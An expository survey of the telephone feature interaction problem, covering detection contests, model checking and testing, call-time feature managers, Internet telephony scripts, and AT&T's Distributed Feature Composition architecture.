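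Leaving detail out of the model also makes the search smaller, but it can change the result. Au and Atlee left out exact times, so they could not detect the race, and their program explored calls that could never happen. For instance, after the called person hangs up, the network waits for a limited time before releasing the line, but in a model without durations, the other features can do any number of things during that wait. A model with too much detail includes choices specific to one implementation, and the program reports clashes between those choices as if they were clashes between the features.

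It is just as easy to describe customers' behavior incorrectly. A model of the network needs assumptions about its users, for example that nobody can hang up twice without lifting the receiver in between. Du Bousquet's team once used Lesar to prove a property that turned out to be false. They had described the users too restrictively, so the search never reached the calls in which the property failed. The proof showed no sign of this mistake. Du Bousquet concludes that nobody should rely on Lesar's result without also simulating the users or the properties.

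Calder and colleagues treat non-monotonicity as the fundamental difficulty. In ordinary logic, adding a statement never invalidates a conclusion drawn from the earlier ones. Adding a feature can, because a new feature nearly always changes the basic service. In the plain telephone service, a caller who rings a busy line gets the busy signal. An engineer could use this to prove that automatic callback works, since callback starts from the busy signal. If the company then introduces call waiting, someone who calls the busy line hears ringing instead, and the proof no longer applies, even though nobody has changed callback. Any proof that relied on the changed part of the basic service has to be done again.

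Velthuijsen first described the problem and proposed using non-monotonic logics, in which an earlier conclusion may be withdrawn when new information is added. Most researchers kept ordinary logic and added special techniques to it. Of these techniques, Calder and colleagues single out Robert Hall's foreground and background models. A feature's foreground is the behaviour it exists to provide, and its background is the ordinary behaviour that comes with it.

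For example, the foreground of call waiting is the tone that announces a second call on a busy line. A full description of a feature that displays the caller's number might include, as background, the ordinary rule that a busy line returns the busy signal. A line-by-line comparison of the two descriptions would report a contradiction, though customers can use both features together without trouble. Hall's method discards this contradiction as spurious because it is between the foreground of one feature and the background of the other. It keeps the interaction between call waiting and forwarding when busy, because their foregrounds clash. Separating foreground from background needs some care. In a description of OCS, the rule that a call ends at the number dialled looks like background, but forwarding breaks that rule.

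### The contests of 1998 and 2000

Researchers mostly tested their methods on examples of their own choosing, which made the methods hard to compare. Griffeth and three colleagues therefore organised a contest for the fifth workshop on feature interactions, in 1998. According to *A feature interaction benchmark for the first feature interaction detection contest* (2000), entrants had to use automated tools to find interactions between pairs of features from the requirements alone. The organisers published ten features on 15 February and gave entrants five months to analyse them. They then released two more and allowed about two weeks to analyse these against each other and the original ten. *Feature interaction detection contest of the Fifth International Workshop on Feature Interactions* (2000) records six entries.

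Du Bousquet's team won the award for the best tool with one that relied on testing instead of exhaustive search. The organisers had drawn each feature as a diagram of events, and the team turned the diagrams into a running simulation of a network with four customers. A program called Lutess then acted as the customers, lifting receivers, dialling and hanging up at random, but only in ways that are physically possible. Another program monitored the simulation and reported whenever a property failed. The team tested 78 configurations of the twelve features, made up of 66 pairs of different features and 12 cases of a feature with itself. For each configuration, it checked 5 to 10 properties in 10 to 20 runs of 1,000 to 10,000 steps.

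The winning team reported 83 interactions. According to the contest committee's list of the interactions it believed to exist, 14 of these were invalid and the team had missed 19 others. Du Bousquet also says that three quarters of the reported interactions were valid, although 14 invalid reports out of 83 would leave about five sixths. On either figure, the tool found a little over three quarters of the interactions on the committee's list.

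Nearly all the errors came from the wording of properties. The Teen Line feature restricts outgoing calls at certain times of day, such as homework hours, unless the caller enters a code. The team inferred that a subscriber should not pay for any calls during those hours. When the subscriber's line forwarded an incoming call, the subscriber paid for the forwarded part, so the tool reported an interaction. The committee disagreed, because Teen Line's requirements did not mention charges. The tool also missed several interactions with call waiting. The team had assumed that hanging up ends a call, as it does with most features, and so had written no property about how calls end. With call waiting, a customer who hangs up may still have somebody on hold.

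The way the team combined features also affected what the tool found. Suppose A forwards calls to B, both have a display for callers' numbers, and somebody rings A. The caller's number appears on A's telephone, which isn't ringing, but not on B's, which is. The team counted these as two interactions. In one version of the simulation, forwarding took priority over the display feature. Forwarding sends nothing to A's display, so that display stayed blank and the tool found only the missing number on B's telephone. The tool found more interactions with a second version, which merged the outputs of both features and marked any disagreement as undefined. If the real switch also gives forwarding priority, the problem on A's telephone doesn't occur. If it combines the features differently, the first version may have hidden a real problem.

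The team then ran Lutess and Lesar on the same twelve pairs. Lutess found 12 interactions and Lesar found 6. All the interactions Lesar missed were in the four pairs it could not handle, and the two tools agreed on the other eight. Lesar's one advantage was that, where it finished, it proved the property for every way of assigning the features to customers, while the testers had to choose the assignments by hand and could have chosen badly. The testers also had no clear point at which to stop, so they added programs to count how often each feature came into use during the runs. Du Bousquet concludes from this that testing is the better method for the problem. But the comparison used only one model checker on twelve small pairs with 1990s hardware, so the result may be due more to limited memory than to the nature of telephone software.

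Both tools checked safety properties, which require that something bad never happens. Other properties require that something eventually happens, such as a caller getting through, and no finite test can show that such a property has been violated. Du Bousquet and Gaudoin later approached these properties by statistically analyzing how long customers wait for service (*Telephony feature validation against eventuality properties and interaction detection*, 2005).

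The journal *Computer Networks* published the best papers from the contest. Researchr's contents page for the journal lists Hall's foreground and background models, a hybrid method by Siddiqi and Atlee, and an approach based on LOTOS, a formal language for describing communicating processes. The editors thought every approach gave useful insight, though each of these teams had tackled the problem differently.

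A second contest followed at the sixth workshop, in Glasgow in May 2000. The organisers hoped to catalogue interactions as well as compare tools, and the University of Stirling's contest page encouraged entrants to consider interactions among three features. In the second phase, the organisers added call transfer and group ringing, in which an incoming call rings several telephones. *Results of the Second Feature Interaction Contest (Analysis)* (Kolberg, Magill and colleagues, 2000) reports several submissions. Calder and colleagues, three of whom helped to write that analysis, say that entrants in the two contests found unexpected interactions, which is the best sign that the tools could do more than confirm what engineers already knew.

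### PathStar and the verdict on off-line methods

Both contests used features that the organisers had written for them. Gerard Holzmann and Margaret Smith of Bell Labs worked on a commercial product, Lucent's PathStar access server, using SPIN, a model checker that Holzmann had developed. *Automating Software Feature Verification* (2000) describes FeaVer, the system they built around SPIN, which covered a significant part of PathStar's call-processing software. FeaVer kept a database of feature requirements and the latest result for each. An engineer could start a check from a web browser, and if the software violated a requirement, the system usually reported it within minutes, either as a chart of the signals exchanged or as a trace through the product's own source code. The engineer could then rerun the check to test a repair.

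This answers two of the objections above. A new feature that invalidates an earlier proof is less of a problem when an engineer can repeat the check in minutes. The check also reported where each error was in the real program, so engineers knew that the errors were not only in the model. But Holzmann and Smith could read all of the software because Lucent owned it, while an operator running features from several competing vendors could not have done so.

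Calder and colleagues reach a mostly discouraging overall judgement, with PathStar as an exception. They found that most case studies of formal methods covered very few experiments, and that researchers tested the methods on interactions they already knew about, although the field aimed to find new ones. Formal methods, they write, "seem promising but have not yet delivered any clear advances". The software engineering techniques were in a similar position. Of the 18 in the paper's table, including several filters, researchers had tried four at industrial scale and nine in case studies, and reported no experiments for the other five.

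Calder and colleagues do not conclude that the work failed. Formal methods exposed non-monotonicity and forced engineers to state their assumptions, which matters because unstated assumptions cause many interactions. Calder and colleagues also suspect that the published record understates what industry did. Telephone companies were reluctant to discuss their methods, so the reviewers could only assume that some of the research had reached practice. The assumption may be right, but an outsider cannot check it. In an earlier survey, *The feature and service interaction problem in telecommunications systems*, Keck and Kuehn (1998) argued that no single approach could cope with the problem, because interactions have such different sources, from conflicting requirements to competition for a resource.

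All these methods require somebody to have a description of both features before the second one goes into service. This is reasonable within one company's range of services, where Calder and colleagues report the view that most known approaches would work. Competing companies can't meet the requirement for combinations of their features, because nobody can list all the features running at a given time. For those combinations, Calder and colleagues expect that the only useful methods will be ones that work during the call and need no detailed knowledge of the features.

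## Detecting and resolving interactions during a call

On-line methods became attractive when telephone companies began to lose control over the features on their own networks. Tsang and Magill (1998), in *The network operator's perspective*, expected regulators in many countries to force the established operators to open their networks to other service providers. Calder and colleagues thought the newcomers would compete on features, because carrying calls was becoming a commodity. Each would want to release its features quickly and make them slightly different from everyone else's, so the networks would end up with many similar services. Companies in that position keep their designs private, and Kolberg and Magill add that vendors may release services without any specification at all.

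Off-line methods resolve interactions by redesigning features. They still suit the features in one provider's portfolio, but not combinations of features from rival providers. Suppose A buys OCS from one company and B buys CF from another. Even if A's company found the interaction, it could not make B's company change anything.

An on-line method only has to handle the features involved in the current call. It works on the real software instead of a model, and it covers a new feature from the first call that uses it. But detecting an interaction during a call is not much use unless the method can also resolve it. It has to do so immediately, because people are waiting on the line, and with very little information. Calder and colleagues found that the methods with the most advance knowledge of the features chose the best resolutions, but that knowledge is not available in an open market.

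### Three kinds of feature manager

A feature manager sits between the features and the telephone lines and can intercept, delay or block messages between them. The international standard for the intelligent network included a basic feature manager, which prevented several services from being active in the same section of a call. This prevents many conflicts but also rules out combinations that would have worked.

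Later designs used tables to be more selective. Homayoon and Singh gave the manager tables of the relations between pairs of features. When a customer tries to switch on or use one feature, the manager checks the status of the other and allows or refuses the request. Cain's manager uses its tables to pass each event only to features listed as compatible. Fritsche described each feature by its "roles", meaning its effects on a device, and had the manager watch for violations of those roles. His manager still took its resolutions from a matrix filled in beforehand.

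Tables of feature pairs need a lot of upkeep. Adding a feature to a network with a hundred others takes a hundred new entries, while a manager that uses descriptions of single features needs only one new description. The Bell Labs rule about automatic callback and call waiting is the kind of entry a table of pairs would hold. If two features come from rival companies, there may be nobody who understands both well enough to write the entry.

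Tsang and Magill had the system gather the information itself. As Calder and colleagues describe the method, it runs each feature in a closed environment where no other feature is active and stores a record of its behaviour, called a "signature", in a database. The manager consults these signatures during live calls. Aggoun and Combes proposed a similar scheme with a passive observer before release and an active one afterwards. These methods can handle old, poorly documented switching software because they can record all of it as if it were one more feature.

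Somebody still has to run each feature alone before customers use it, and a company cannot do this with a feature on a rival's exchange. The signatures also have to be in one place that the manager can reach. This database grows with the number of features, and Calder and colleagues warn that it will scale only if each signature is small.

### Trying the options and rolling back

Marples and Magill's manager needs no prior information about individual features. It borrows the idea of a transaction from databases. A transaction is a set of changes that stays provisional until the system commits it, and until then the system can undo the changes, or "roll back". In *An Infrastructure for Feature Interaction Resolution in a Multiple Service Environment* (Marples, Magill and Smith, 1995), features propose responses to call events, and the manager can accept or reject these responses. *The Use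 of Rollback to Prevent Incorrect Operation of Features* (Marples and Magill, 1998) applies rollback to the intelligent network.

The manager treats it as an interaction whenever more than one feature tries to handle the same event. For example, suppose B has call waiting and also forwards calls to C when busy. If A calls while B is talking to D, both features try to handle A's call.

1. The manager passes the news of A's call to the basic call software and to B's two features. Each program sits inside a wrapper called a cocoon, which first makes a copy of it. Only the basic call software responds, with a message that B is busy.
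2. The manager passes this message back to all three programs. Call waiting responds with a tone for B's line, and forwarding responds with an instruction to route A's call to C. The manager has two responses to one event, so it treats them as a conflict.
3. It saves the state of the call and tries the tone first, by sending it to the copies as if it had already happened. None of them responds further. The manager records the outcome, in which B hears the tone and A's call waits.
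4. It rolls back to the saved state and tries the forwarding instruction. The outcome this time is that C's telephone rings.
5. So far neither outcome has reached a telephone. The manager selects one, say the tone, and commits it. It sends the real signal to B's line and leaves each feature in the state that matches the choice, with call waiting handling a second call and forwarding idle.

The weak part is the selection, which Calder and colleagues describe as a simple precedence scheme. In the laboratory system, DESK, a human operator chose an option the first time a conflict came up, and the manager reused that choice afterwards. A public network could not keep callers waiting while an operator read through the options.

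Rollback also limits what the features may do while the manager is trying them out. If the software cannot copy a feature, the manager has to restore its state by resetting it and replaying earlier messages. With either method, a trial must not have effects that the manager cannot undo. It may change the manager's own record of a line, for example, but it must not ring a telephone.

The number of options also grows quickly. If the manager considers every subset of the responding features in every order, two features give four options: either one alone, or both in either order. Three features give 15 options and five give 325, and there are more if the manager may interleave the steps of different features. Usually only a few features respond to any one event, which limits the number of options, but the manager has to consider them during the call.

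The manager also has to be placed where it can monitor the whole call. In DESK, as in an office's private exchange, it could monitor every message to and from every user from a single point. In the public network, each exchange controls only its own part of the call. Suppose A forwards to B and B forwards to A. A single manager encounters the second forwarding while it is still exploring the first, so it can detect the loop. In the public network, A's exchange has already committed its forwarding before B's exchange responds, and neither can revoke the other's decision.

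*Hybrid Solutions for Feature Interaction Detection and Resolution*, by Kolberg, Magill and colleagues, sorts interactions by how one feature affects the triggering of another. The table adds an example of each type and describes how a rollback manager would handle it.

| Type | What happens | Example | Can the manager detect it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared trigger | Several features respond to one event | Call waiting and forwarding when busy | Yes |
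| Sequential action | One feature's action triggers another | A feature returns a missed call, and OCS blocks the number | Yes, when the manager passes the first response back to the features |
| Looping | A sequence of actions returns to its start | Two customers forward to each other | Only if one manager sees both customers' features |
| Missed trigger | One feature's action stops another from triggering | Forwarding when busy removes the busy signal that automatic callback needs | No |

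The manager cannot detect a missed trigger because it relies on the features' responses. If forwarding sends the call elsewhere, automatic callback never receives the busy signal that would trigger it, so it never responds. The manager receives a response only from forwarding, as it would if the caller had no callback feature.

Kolberg and colleagues also tried to replace the operator with general rules, which they derived off-line without reference to particular features. The manager still generates the options but discards those that break a rule. Some rules forbid connecting a user to two different resources, routing a call to two places, or routing a call away while changing the user's state. From the remaining options, the manager chooses the one that uses the most features, breaking ties by highest priority and then arbitrarily.

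In the example of B's busy line, these rules seem to discard any option that both forwards A's call and plays the tone. That leaves two options with one feature each, and the manager chooses between them by priority. The rules keep the network from doing something absurd, but they can't determine whether B would prefer the tone or the forwarding.

For sequential actions, the group used the short connection equations from the earlier filter, such as (A, B) → (A, C) for forwarding. This again requires a little advance knowledge, since somebody has to write an equation for each feature. The design still suits the market that Calder, Kolberg and colleagues (2003) assume, in which enterprises "cannot or will not exchange information".

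The group tested ten features in 49 interaction scenarios. In the 28 with shared triggers, the manager always found what the researchers considered the "best" resolution. In the 21 with sequential actions, they concede that the decision was sometimes subjective. The shared-trigger results are encouraging, but the researchers who wrote the rules also judged the outcomes, and the features were familiar.

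### Letting features negotiate

In another approach, the features, or software agents that represent them, decide how to resolve an interaction. Griffeth and Velthuijsen had agents exchange proposals and counter-proposals until they found a goal acceptable to all. They considered three arrangements, in which agents negotiate directly with each other, go through a negotiator that suggests solutions from past experience, or hand their scripts to an arbitrator that decides alone. They concentrated on the version with a negotiator and implemented it on an experimental platform called Touring Machine, but Calder and colleagues found no conclusive report of how well it worked.

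Negotiation could help when a caller with an unlisted number rings a customer who has caller display. A feature manager with a precedence rule would have to favour one customer or the other. With negotiation, the display agent could propose showing the number, the caller's agent could refuse and offer a name instead, and the display agent could accept. That only works if somebody has programmed the agents to treat a name as a partial substitute for a number. Calder and colleagues make the more general point that agents have to be able to detect when their goals interfere, so negotiation still depends on advance knowledge to define what counts as success.

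Buhr and colleagues had agents communicate through a shared data space, or "blackboard", instead of direct messages. Each agent writes information there, and other agents can change it until they reach a common goal. Mitel, a maker of office telephone systems, used the technique in its MediaPath product. Amer and colleagues extended the blackboard so that each agent rates how desirable a goal is from 0 to 100 and adjusts the rating during the call in response to the other agents' ratings. If a conflict remains, the system carries out the event with the highest rating. When B's line is busy, for example, the busy tone might start at 60 and forwarding at 50, but forwarding could rise above the tone if another agent's entry showed that B was in a conference.

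Giving goals numerical values is more flexible than a fixed priority because the result can depend on the circumstances of the call. However, the values have to mean the same thing to everyone. One company can set them consistently for its own product, as Mitel could, but competing feature suppliers would each have a reason to give their own goals high values.

Negotiation also requires features to communicate, and the telephone network gave them almost no way to do so. A feature could detect another only indirectly, through changes in the network's behaviour. Adding agents meant changing the network's architecture, which was much easier in an office system than across a country's exchanges.

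### Ending the call

When a manager has no good basis for choosing, it can end the call, as many on-line methods did. Calder and colleagues question whether this is a bad resolution. A single call is very cheap, so losing one will at most annoy the people involved. An elaborate search for a better resolution takes processing time, and its result may still confuse them.

Telephony also suits this approach because a call that fails before anybody answers usually leaves nothing half finished. The caller notices the failure immediately and can redial or try another number. But redialling only helps if the conflict came from timing, because a conflict caused by the features' settings will happen again on the next call.

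The loss also depends on the pair of features. With OCS and CF, ending the call gives the person who set up the screening list what they wanted, at the expense of B's forwarding. With call waiting and forwarding when busy, ending the call is worse than using either feature alone, because B subscribed to two ways of not missing a call and misses it anyway. For a call to an emergency number, the argument that losing a single call matters little does not hold.

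### When customers write the features

Internet telephony let customers write features as well as buy them. Lennox and Schulzrinne developed the Call Processing Language (CPL) for this purpose. A user writes a script and uploads it to the server that handles their calls. The script is a tree of decisions based on such things as the caller's address or the time of day. Each branch ends by passing the call on, telling the caller's system to try another address, or rejecting the call. CPL forbids loops and recursion so that a single script cannot easily go wrong in those ways (Wang, Xu and Reiff-Marganiec, *Online Detection of Feature Interactions of CPL Services*), but two people's scripts can still form a loop together.

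Nakamura, Leelaprute and colleagues (2004), in *On detecting feature interactions in the programmable service environment of Internet telephony*, looked first for mistakes within one script. They defined eight warnings that a program can check for without placing a call. One is for scripts that reject calls on every path. Another is for scripts that test for an address and then, in the branch for all other addresses, send the call to the address they tested for. A third is for scripts that forward a call to several addresses at once.

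The researchers ran an example of each of the eight kinds of warning on VOCAL, an open-source Internet telephone system, and all eight caused the predicted problem. In the example with several addresses, the script called two telephones and a voice mail service at the same time. Voice mail answers at once, so neither telephone got the call. Some of the warnings only point out redundant code rather than errors. The researchers also found a flaw in one of VOCAL's own five features. If a user set one rule to screen numbers beginning with 40 and another to screen numbers beginning with 400, the system would never reach the second rule.

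Nakamura and colleagues then applied the same warnings to pairs of scripts. Suppose Alice's script blocks calls to Bob, Chris's script sends calls from Alice's domain to Bob, and Alice calls Chris. The program joins the scripts by inserting Chris's rules for incoming calls at the point where Alice's script passes the call on. The combined script first rejects calls to Bob and then, in the branch for everybody else, sends the call to Bob. This triggers the warning about reusing a tested address, which neither script triggers alone. The method can also detect that Alice can never reach Bob if she blocks her outgoing calls in the morning and he rejects incoming calls in the afternoon, because the combined script rejects every call.

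They tested the method on 12 pairings of VOCAL's ready-made features, with the two features in each pairing belonging to different users. By simulation and by watching the real system, they found interactions in six pairings. The method detected five of these and raised no warning about the six pairings where they had found none.

Three of the five were forwarding loops. VOCAL detected each loop and rejected the call, but the caller got no explanation. The researchers still counted these as problems, even though ending the call had resolved the interaction. In the other two, one user had blocked a number and the person he called had forwarded calls to that number. VOCAL didn't connect the call or tell the caller that it had failed. The line stayed silent while the caller's system redialled until it timed out.

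The method missed an interaction between a feature that hides the caller's identity and one that screens incoming callers. A caller on the screening list got through by being anonymous. VOCAL hid the identity with its own keyword, which was not part of the CPL standard, and the warnings covered only the standard language. Detecting five of the six interactions is a good result on simple features, but all five involved loops or the reuse of a tested address. Nakamura and colleagues expected other warnings to become useful with more sophisticated features, which they left for later work.

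To use the method on live calls, they proposed a detection server with an up-to-date copy of every user's script. When someone places a call, the telephone server pauses it and has the detection server combine the relevant scripts. If there is a warning, the system asks the caller whether to continue. This is practical on a single server or among providers that trust each other. Elsewhere, users may not want to share scripts that contain their forwarding addresses and the names of people they screen out, and some administrators may refuse to install the software. The method also can't automatically resolve the interactions it finds.

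Wang and colleagues built a manager that compares connections instead of whole scripts. It lists the connections that features allow and those they forbid. In their test, Alice's originating call screening (OCS) forbids calls to Carl, and Bob forwards all his calls to Carl. When Alice calls Bob, OCS does nothing, but the manager reads the OCS script and records the connection from Alice to Carl as forbidden. Bob's forwarding then requests a call from Alice to Carl. The manager finds this connection on the forbidden list and reports an interaction. A manager that waits for two features to respond to the same event could have missed the interaction, because OCS never responds.

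The researchers also describe how the manager would recognise loops and calls that connect somebody with a stranger. For example, if B forwards A's call to C, who is busy and later uses a feature that returns the call, A hears from someone they never rang. But the researchers report testing only the case of Alice, Bob and Carl, on one computer running VOCAL. The algorithm assumes that a call involves at most two features, and it notifies the user of an interaction instead of resolving it. The researchers left interactions across several servers for later.

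Lennox and Schulzrinne suggest why interactions are so much harder to manage across separate servers. They call an interaction cooperative if everyone involved would prefer to avoid it, as when voice mail answers before a person can, and adversarial if one person is trying to get around another's feature. An on-line manager can help with cooperative interactions if the features give it enough information, but in adversarial ones someone has a reason to give it false information. Internet addresses are easy to get, so a caller on a screening list can take a new one, and a user whose own server blocks a call may be able to contact the other person's device directly.

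Their remedies for adversarial interactions are mostly security measures, such as requiring callers to prove their identity or using a firewall to stop calls from bypassing the server. For cooperative interactions, they propose that third parties offer test calls so customers can check that their features work in the real network. They also propose that callers state what they want. For example, a caller could mark a call "do not forward" so that a busy signal comes back and automatic callback can start. Such a mark could prevent a missed trigger that a rollback manager would never detect.

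### Few systems reached customers

By 2003, few on-line methods had been used outside the laboratory. Calder and colleagues list ten of them and record experimental results for five, two of which had industrial trials. They found no conclusive study of industrial use. Touring Machine and MediaPath appeared to be the only industrial implementations, and both used negotiation. The feature managers were mainly academic prototypes, and DESK was the closest to a real system. Research on on-line methods was also sparse, with about one paper for every two on software engineering and four on formal methods, and the number of on-line papers at the main conferences was falling.

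Calder and colleagues found this puzzling because they thought on-line methods very promising, though several of them had developed such methods and so weren't neutral. They offer two explanations, both labelled as speculation. Engineers may have been able to handle the interactions they met pragmatically at design time, and the network changes that on-line methods required were too expensive. The slow arrival of competition may also have contributed. One aim of the intelligent network was to let independent companies provide services, and Calder and colleagues write that it did not achieve this. While one company supplied most of a network's features, it had less need for a manager that could deal with other companies' features.

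Processing time was another obstacle. An off-line check can run overnight, but a manager delays live calls, even those with no conflict. Kolberg and Magill also blame researchers. They say very few of the published methods for feature interaction, on-line or off-line, reached practice because their inventors often overlooked business issues. They single out methods that need detailed knowledge of the services.

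Internet telephony removes one of the technical obstacles, because features on different machines can send each other messages directly. The features still need a shared vocabulary. Lennox and Schulzrinne imagine a caller who asks to reach only the family goldfish. The network can carry the request, but the receiving system can't act on it unless it recognises "goldfish" as a category.

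## Designs that settle in advance which feature acts

Off-line methods look for bad combinations of features before release, and a feature manager deals with them one call at a time. Designers can also choose a general rule in advance that defines the result for every possible set of features, including sets no one has examined. Calder and colleagues identify this as a trend in software engineering work on feature interaction, in which an architecture limits designers to "safe" arrangements of features.

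### A priority rule for busy lines

Zave's busy treatments, where the system picks the highest-priority action whose condition holds, are a simple case. Suppose a subscriber has three:

| Action | Condition, when the line is busy | Priority |
|---|---|---|
| Play the call-waiting tone | She is not in a conference call | 3 |
| Forward the call to her assistant | It is office hours | 2 |
| Offer voice mail | Always | 1 |

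If someone rings while she is talking to a friend, she hears the tone. During a morning conference the call goes to her assistant, and during an evening conference it goes to voice mail. She then adds a fourth treatment, with priority 4, that sends calls from her children's school to her husband's mobile. If the school rings during an evening conference, the call now goes to his mobile instead of voice mail. The voice mail feature acts in fewer cases than before, although nobody edited it.

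If ten treatments each have a different priority, the priority rule determines which one acts in all 1,023 combinations of conditions that could hold at once. Without the rule, the ten treatments could need 45 written exceptions, one for each pair.

Bredereke considers it a drawback that the rule also hides the interactions. An engineer who read only the description of voice mail would expect it to take the school's call. The priority list does at least put the missing information in one place.

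Choosing one feature in advance works for busy treatments, the features that handle calls to a busy line, because they are alternatives and a caller needs only one. Many other features should act together on the same call. For example, a subscriber with voice mail and parallel ringing, which rings several telephones at once, wants both, so choosing only one would be wrong.

### A chain of boxes

Pamela Zave and Michael Jackson, a researcher in requirements engineering, designed an architecture for such features called Distributed Feature Composition (DFC). They had the idea in December 1996 and published it in 1998, according to *Distributed Feature Composition*, a history on Zave's website. Telephone software was in a poor state at the time. Zave writes in *From Architecture to Requirements* that the organisation behind one large switch produced "1 line of code per meeting".

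In DFC, each feature is a separate program called a box. To connect two telephones, the network builds a chain of boxes between them, joined by small internal calls. According to Bond, Cheung and colleagues in *Experience with Component-Based Development of a Telecommunication Service*, a box must be able to do its job without help from other boxes, need no information about what is at the other end of its calls, and be undetectable when it has nothing to do.

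A box can do four things with a call that reaches it:

- Pass it on unchanged, as originating call screening (OCS) does when the number is not on the list.
- Change it, as call forwarding (CF) does when it replaces the number called.
- Absorb it, as call blocking does when it plays a ringing tone to an unwelcome caller and goes no further.
- Start new calls, as parallel ringing does.

A box that passes on a call stays in the chain, and all later signals between the two ends travel through it. Voice mail can therefore let a call through and take over if nobody answers.

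A program called the router chooses each box in turn. It looks at the calling number (the source), the called number (the target), the features each has subscribed to, the precedence order and a history that travels with the call. The chain has two parts, the source region for the caller's features and the target region for the called party's. The router works as follows:

1. It sends the call through the source features of the calling number.
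2. When none are left, it sends the call through the target features of the called number.
3. When none of those are left, it connects the call to the telephone.

If a box in the source region changes the source, or a box in the target region changes the target, the router continues with the new number's features for that region.

When one number has several features in the same region, precedence determines their sequence. Zave's FAQ lists failures that can occur when a subscriber has some combination of five features, and gives the sequence that prevents each failure in a DFC chain. The five features include Quiet Time, which asks callers whether the call is urgent and disconnects them if it isn't, and selective forwarding, which forwards only certain calls.

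| Failure | Sequence that prevents it |
|---|---|
| An unwelcome caller hears ringing, and voice mail takes a message | Call blocking, then voice mail |
| Nobody answers a forwarded call, and forwarding has switched off voice mail | Voice mail, then selective forwarding |
| Quiet Time turns away a caller whom the subscriber wanted to forward | Selective forwarding, then Quiet Time |
| Voice mail answers because one telephone is busy, though others are still ringing | Voice mail, then parallel ringing |

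In the first case, call blocking absorbs the call, so the router never adds voice mail to the chain. In the second, voice mail is already in the chain when the forwarding happens and can take the message afterwards. Only three of the 120 possible orders of the five features meet all four requirements. An engineer has to find one of these orders only once. The subscriber can then switch any feature on or off, because removing one does not change the order of the others.

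### Screening and forwarding in the chain

The result is less satisfying when A has OCS with C's number on the list, B forwards calls to C, and A calls B.

1. The router finds OCS among A's source features. The target is B, who is not on the list, so the box passes the call on.
2. A has no other source features, so the router turns to B's target features and finds CF, which changes the target to C.
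3. The router goes on with C's target features, if there are any, and then C's telephone rings.

A reaches C, as in the old network. Giving CF precedence over OCS would not change this, because the router always finishes the source region before it starts the target region. DFC makes the outcome definite, but it is still the one the person who set up the list wanted to prevent.

The same procedure gives mixed results on the earlier forwarding cases. The child who forwards the home line to a blocked number and then dials home still gets through. But the customer who blocks long-distance calls and forwards his own calls to a friend's long-distance number gets the right result, because the source is the caller's number and his own OCS box never enters the chain. In another of Zave's examples, Bob forwards his calls to Carol, who has switched on Do Not Disturb, but her telephone rings anyway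 because the feature ignores forwarded calls. DFC avoids this because the router sends the call through the features of every number to which it is forwarded.

The OCS box stays in the chain, so CF could in principle send C's number back to it, but Zave's rules for features that change addresses would not allow that. Under their privacy principle, people may hide a private address behind a more public one. If B's features replace B's number with another, boxes nearer the caller should not be able to see the new number. This protects a doctor who forwards her practice number to her home, but it also keeps OCS from getting the number it needs to screen the call.

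Two of her other rules do prevent failures described earlier. A feature in the target region may not change the source address, so when Bob forwards Alice's call to Carol, the call still carries Alice's number and Carol's block on that number works. If such a feature changes the target address, the new address must be more concrete. Zave ranks a group or a public role above the person who represents it, and a person above the device where that person is. A call that only moves down this ranking can't return to an address it has left, so forwarding loops are impossible.

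The drawback is that some ordinary behaviour breaks the rules. Forwarding from one person to another does not obviously move down the ranking, unless the second person is standing in for a role held by the first. Zave calls the rules an ideal that real networks depart from for reasons such as old features that don't comply and connections to untrusted networks. She suggests that engineers could enforce the rules in only part of a network. She writes that she made most of her progress after she stopped trying to accommodate every existing system.

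### Use at AT&T

DFC is one of the few approaches in this field that reached paying customers. A team at AT&T had a first version for Internet telephony running in 1999. The team later used DFC to build the advanced features of CallVantage, AT&T's first public Internet telephone service, which had 100,000 customers.

Bond and colleagues report that they delivered 11 complex features within two months of starting, including voice mail, ten-way calling and moving a call to another telephone partway through. A typical call between two subscribers passed through about 20 boxes. The team analysed interactions while writing the requirements and the code, and found very few bugs in the features afterwards. Most maintenance problems came from connecting the software to other companies' immature equipment. The team struggled with performance throughout, but eventually matched the alternatives approximately.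 It nevertheless describes DFC as "a radical and unpopular technology" in the industry, including at AT&T, because DFC ranks modularity above performance.

These are the designers' own reports, and none compares the work with that of a team that built the same features another way. Cheung and Smith (2009) come closest in *Experience with modularity in an advanced teleconferencing service deployment*. They designed AT&T's teleconferencing service under an early version of DFC and also under SIP Servlets, a Java standard for programs that handle Internet calls. They attribute the large differences between the two designs partly to the frameworks and partly to how settled the requirements were, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of DFC. The SIP Servlet standard later incorporated DFC, which is better evidence that engineers outside the original team found it useful.

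One company wrote the CallVantage features and chose their order. To use the same design, rival companies that will not tell each other what their features do would have to agree on a shared router and precedence list.

### Choosing the order

Someone still has to find a good order, and the number of possible orders grows very quickly as features are added. Ten features can be ordered in 3,628,800 ways. Zimmer and Atlee (2012), in *Ordering Features by Category*, say that telephone features number in the thousands and that ordering them is costly but necessary.

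Zimmer's thesis, *Prioritizing Features Through Categorization* (2007), orders kinds of telephone features instead of single ones. It sorts features into 12 categories and sets out 9 principles of proper behaviour. One principle is that a call which a screening feature should block must never end in a voice connection. A program then simulated calls and searched for the order of categories that best satisfied the principles. A new feature takes its category's place in the order, so no one has to compare it with every other feature. Zimmer reports that the method accurately reproduced orders that people had worked out by hand, with much less effort.

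She also gives three limitations. Some features, such as 911, fit no category, and a human expert may still need to check the result. The search time still grows factorially, now with the number of categories. Twelve categories have about 479 million possible orders, so she needed shortcuts to search them. The principles are also a person's judgement about what telephone users want, which the program takes as given.

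### Default rules in cars and homes

A precedence order ranks the features themselves, but engineers of other systems have tried ranking or combining the features' requests instead. Bocovich and Atlee (2014), in *Variable-Specific Resolutions for Feature Interactions*, did this for cars. They criticise priority schemes as "win/lose", because the system discards everything the losing feature asked for. Their design gives each quantity that features control, such as acceleration or steering, its own small program, called a resolver. The resolver computes one value from the requests for that quantity and isn't told which features sent them.

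Kästner, Kang and Apel (2021), in *Feature Interactions on Steroids*, summarise the rule for speed as always picking the lowest suggestion, because it is the safest. The full rule sorts requests for acceleration into three classes, with the driver's own actions first, then safety features, then the rest, and takes the lowest value in the highest class that contains a request. Suppose cruise control asks for +1 m/s², a speed limiter for −0.5 and a feature that keeps a safe distance from the car in front for −1.5. The car slows at 1.5 m/s². If the driver presses the accelerator and asks for +2, the car speeds up.

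Bocovich and Atlee studied 24 automotive features, which make 276 pairs. The features controlled eight quantities, but only six of these were controlled by more than one feature, so six resolvers were enough. A new feature needs no new resolver unless it controls a new quantity.

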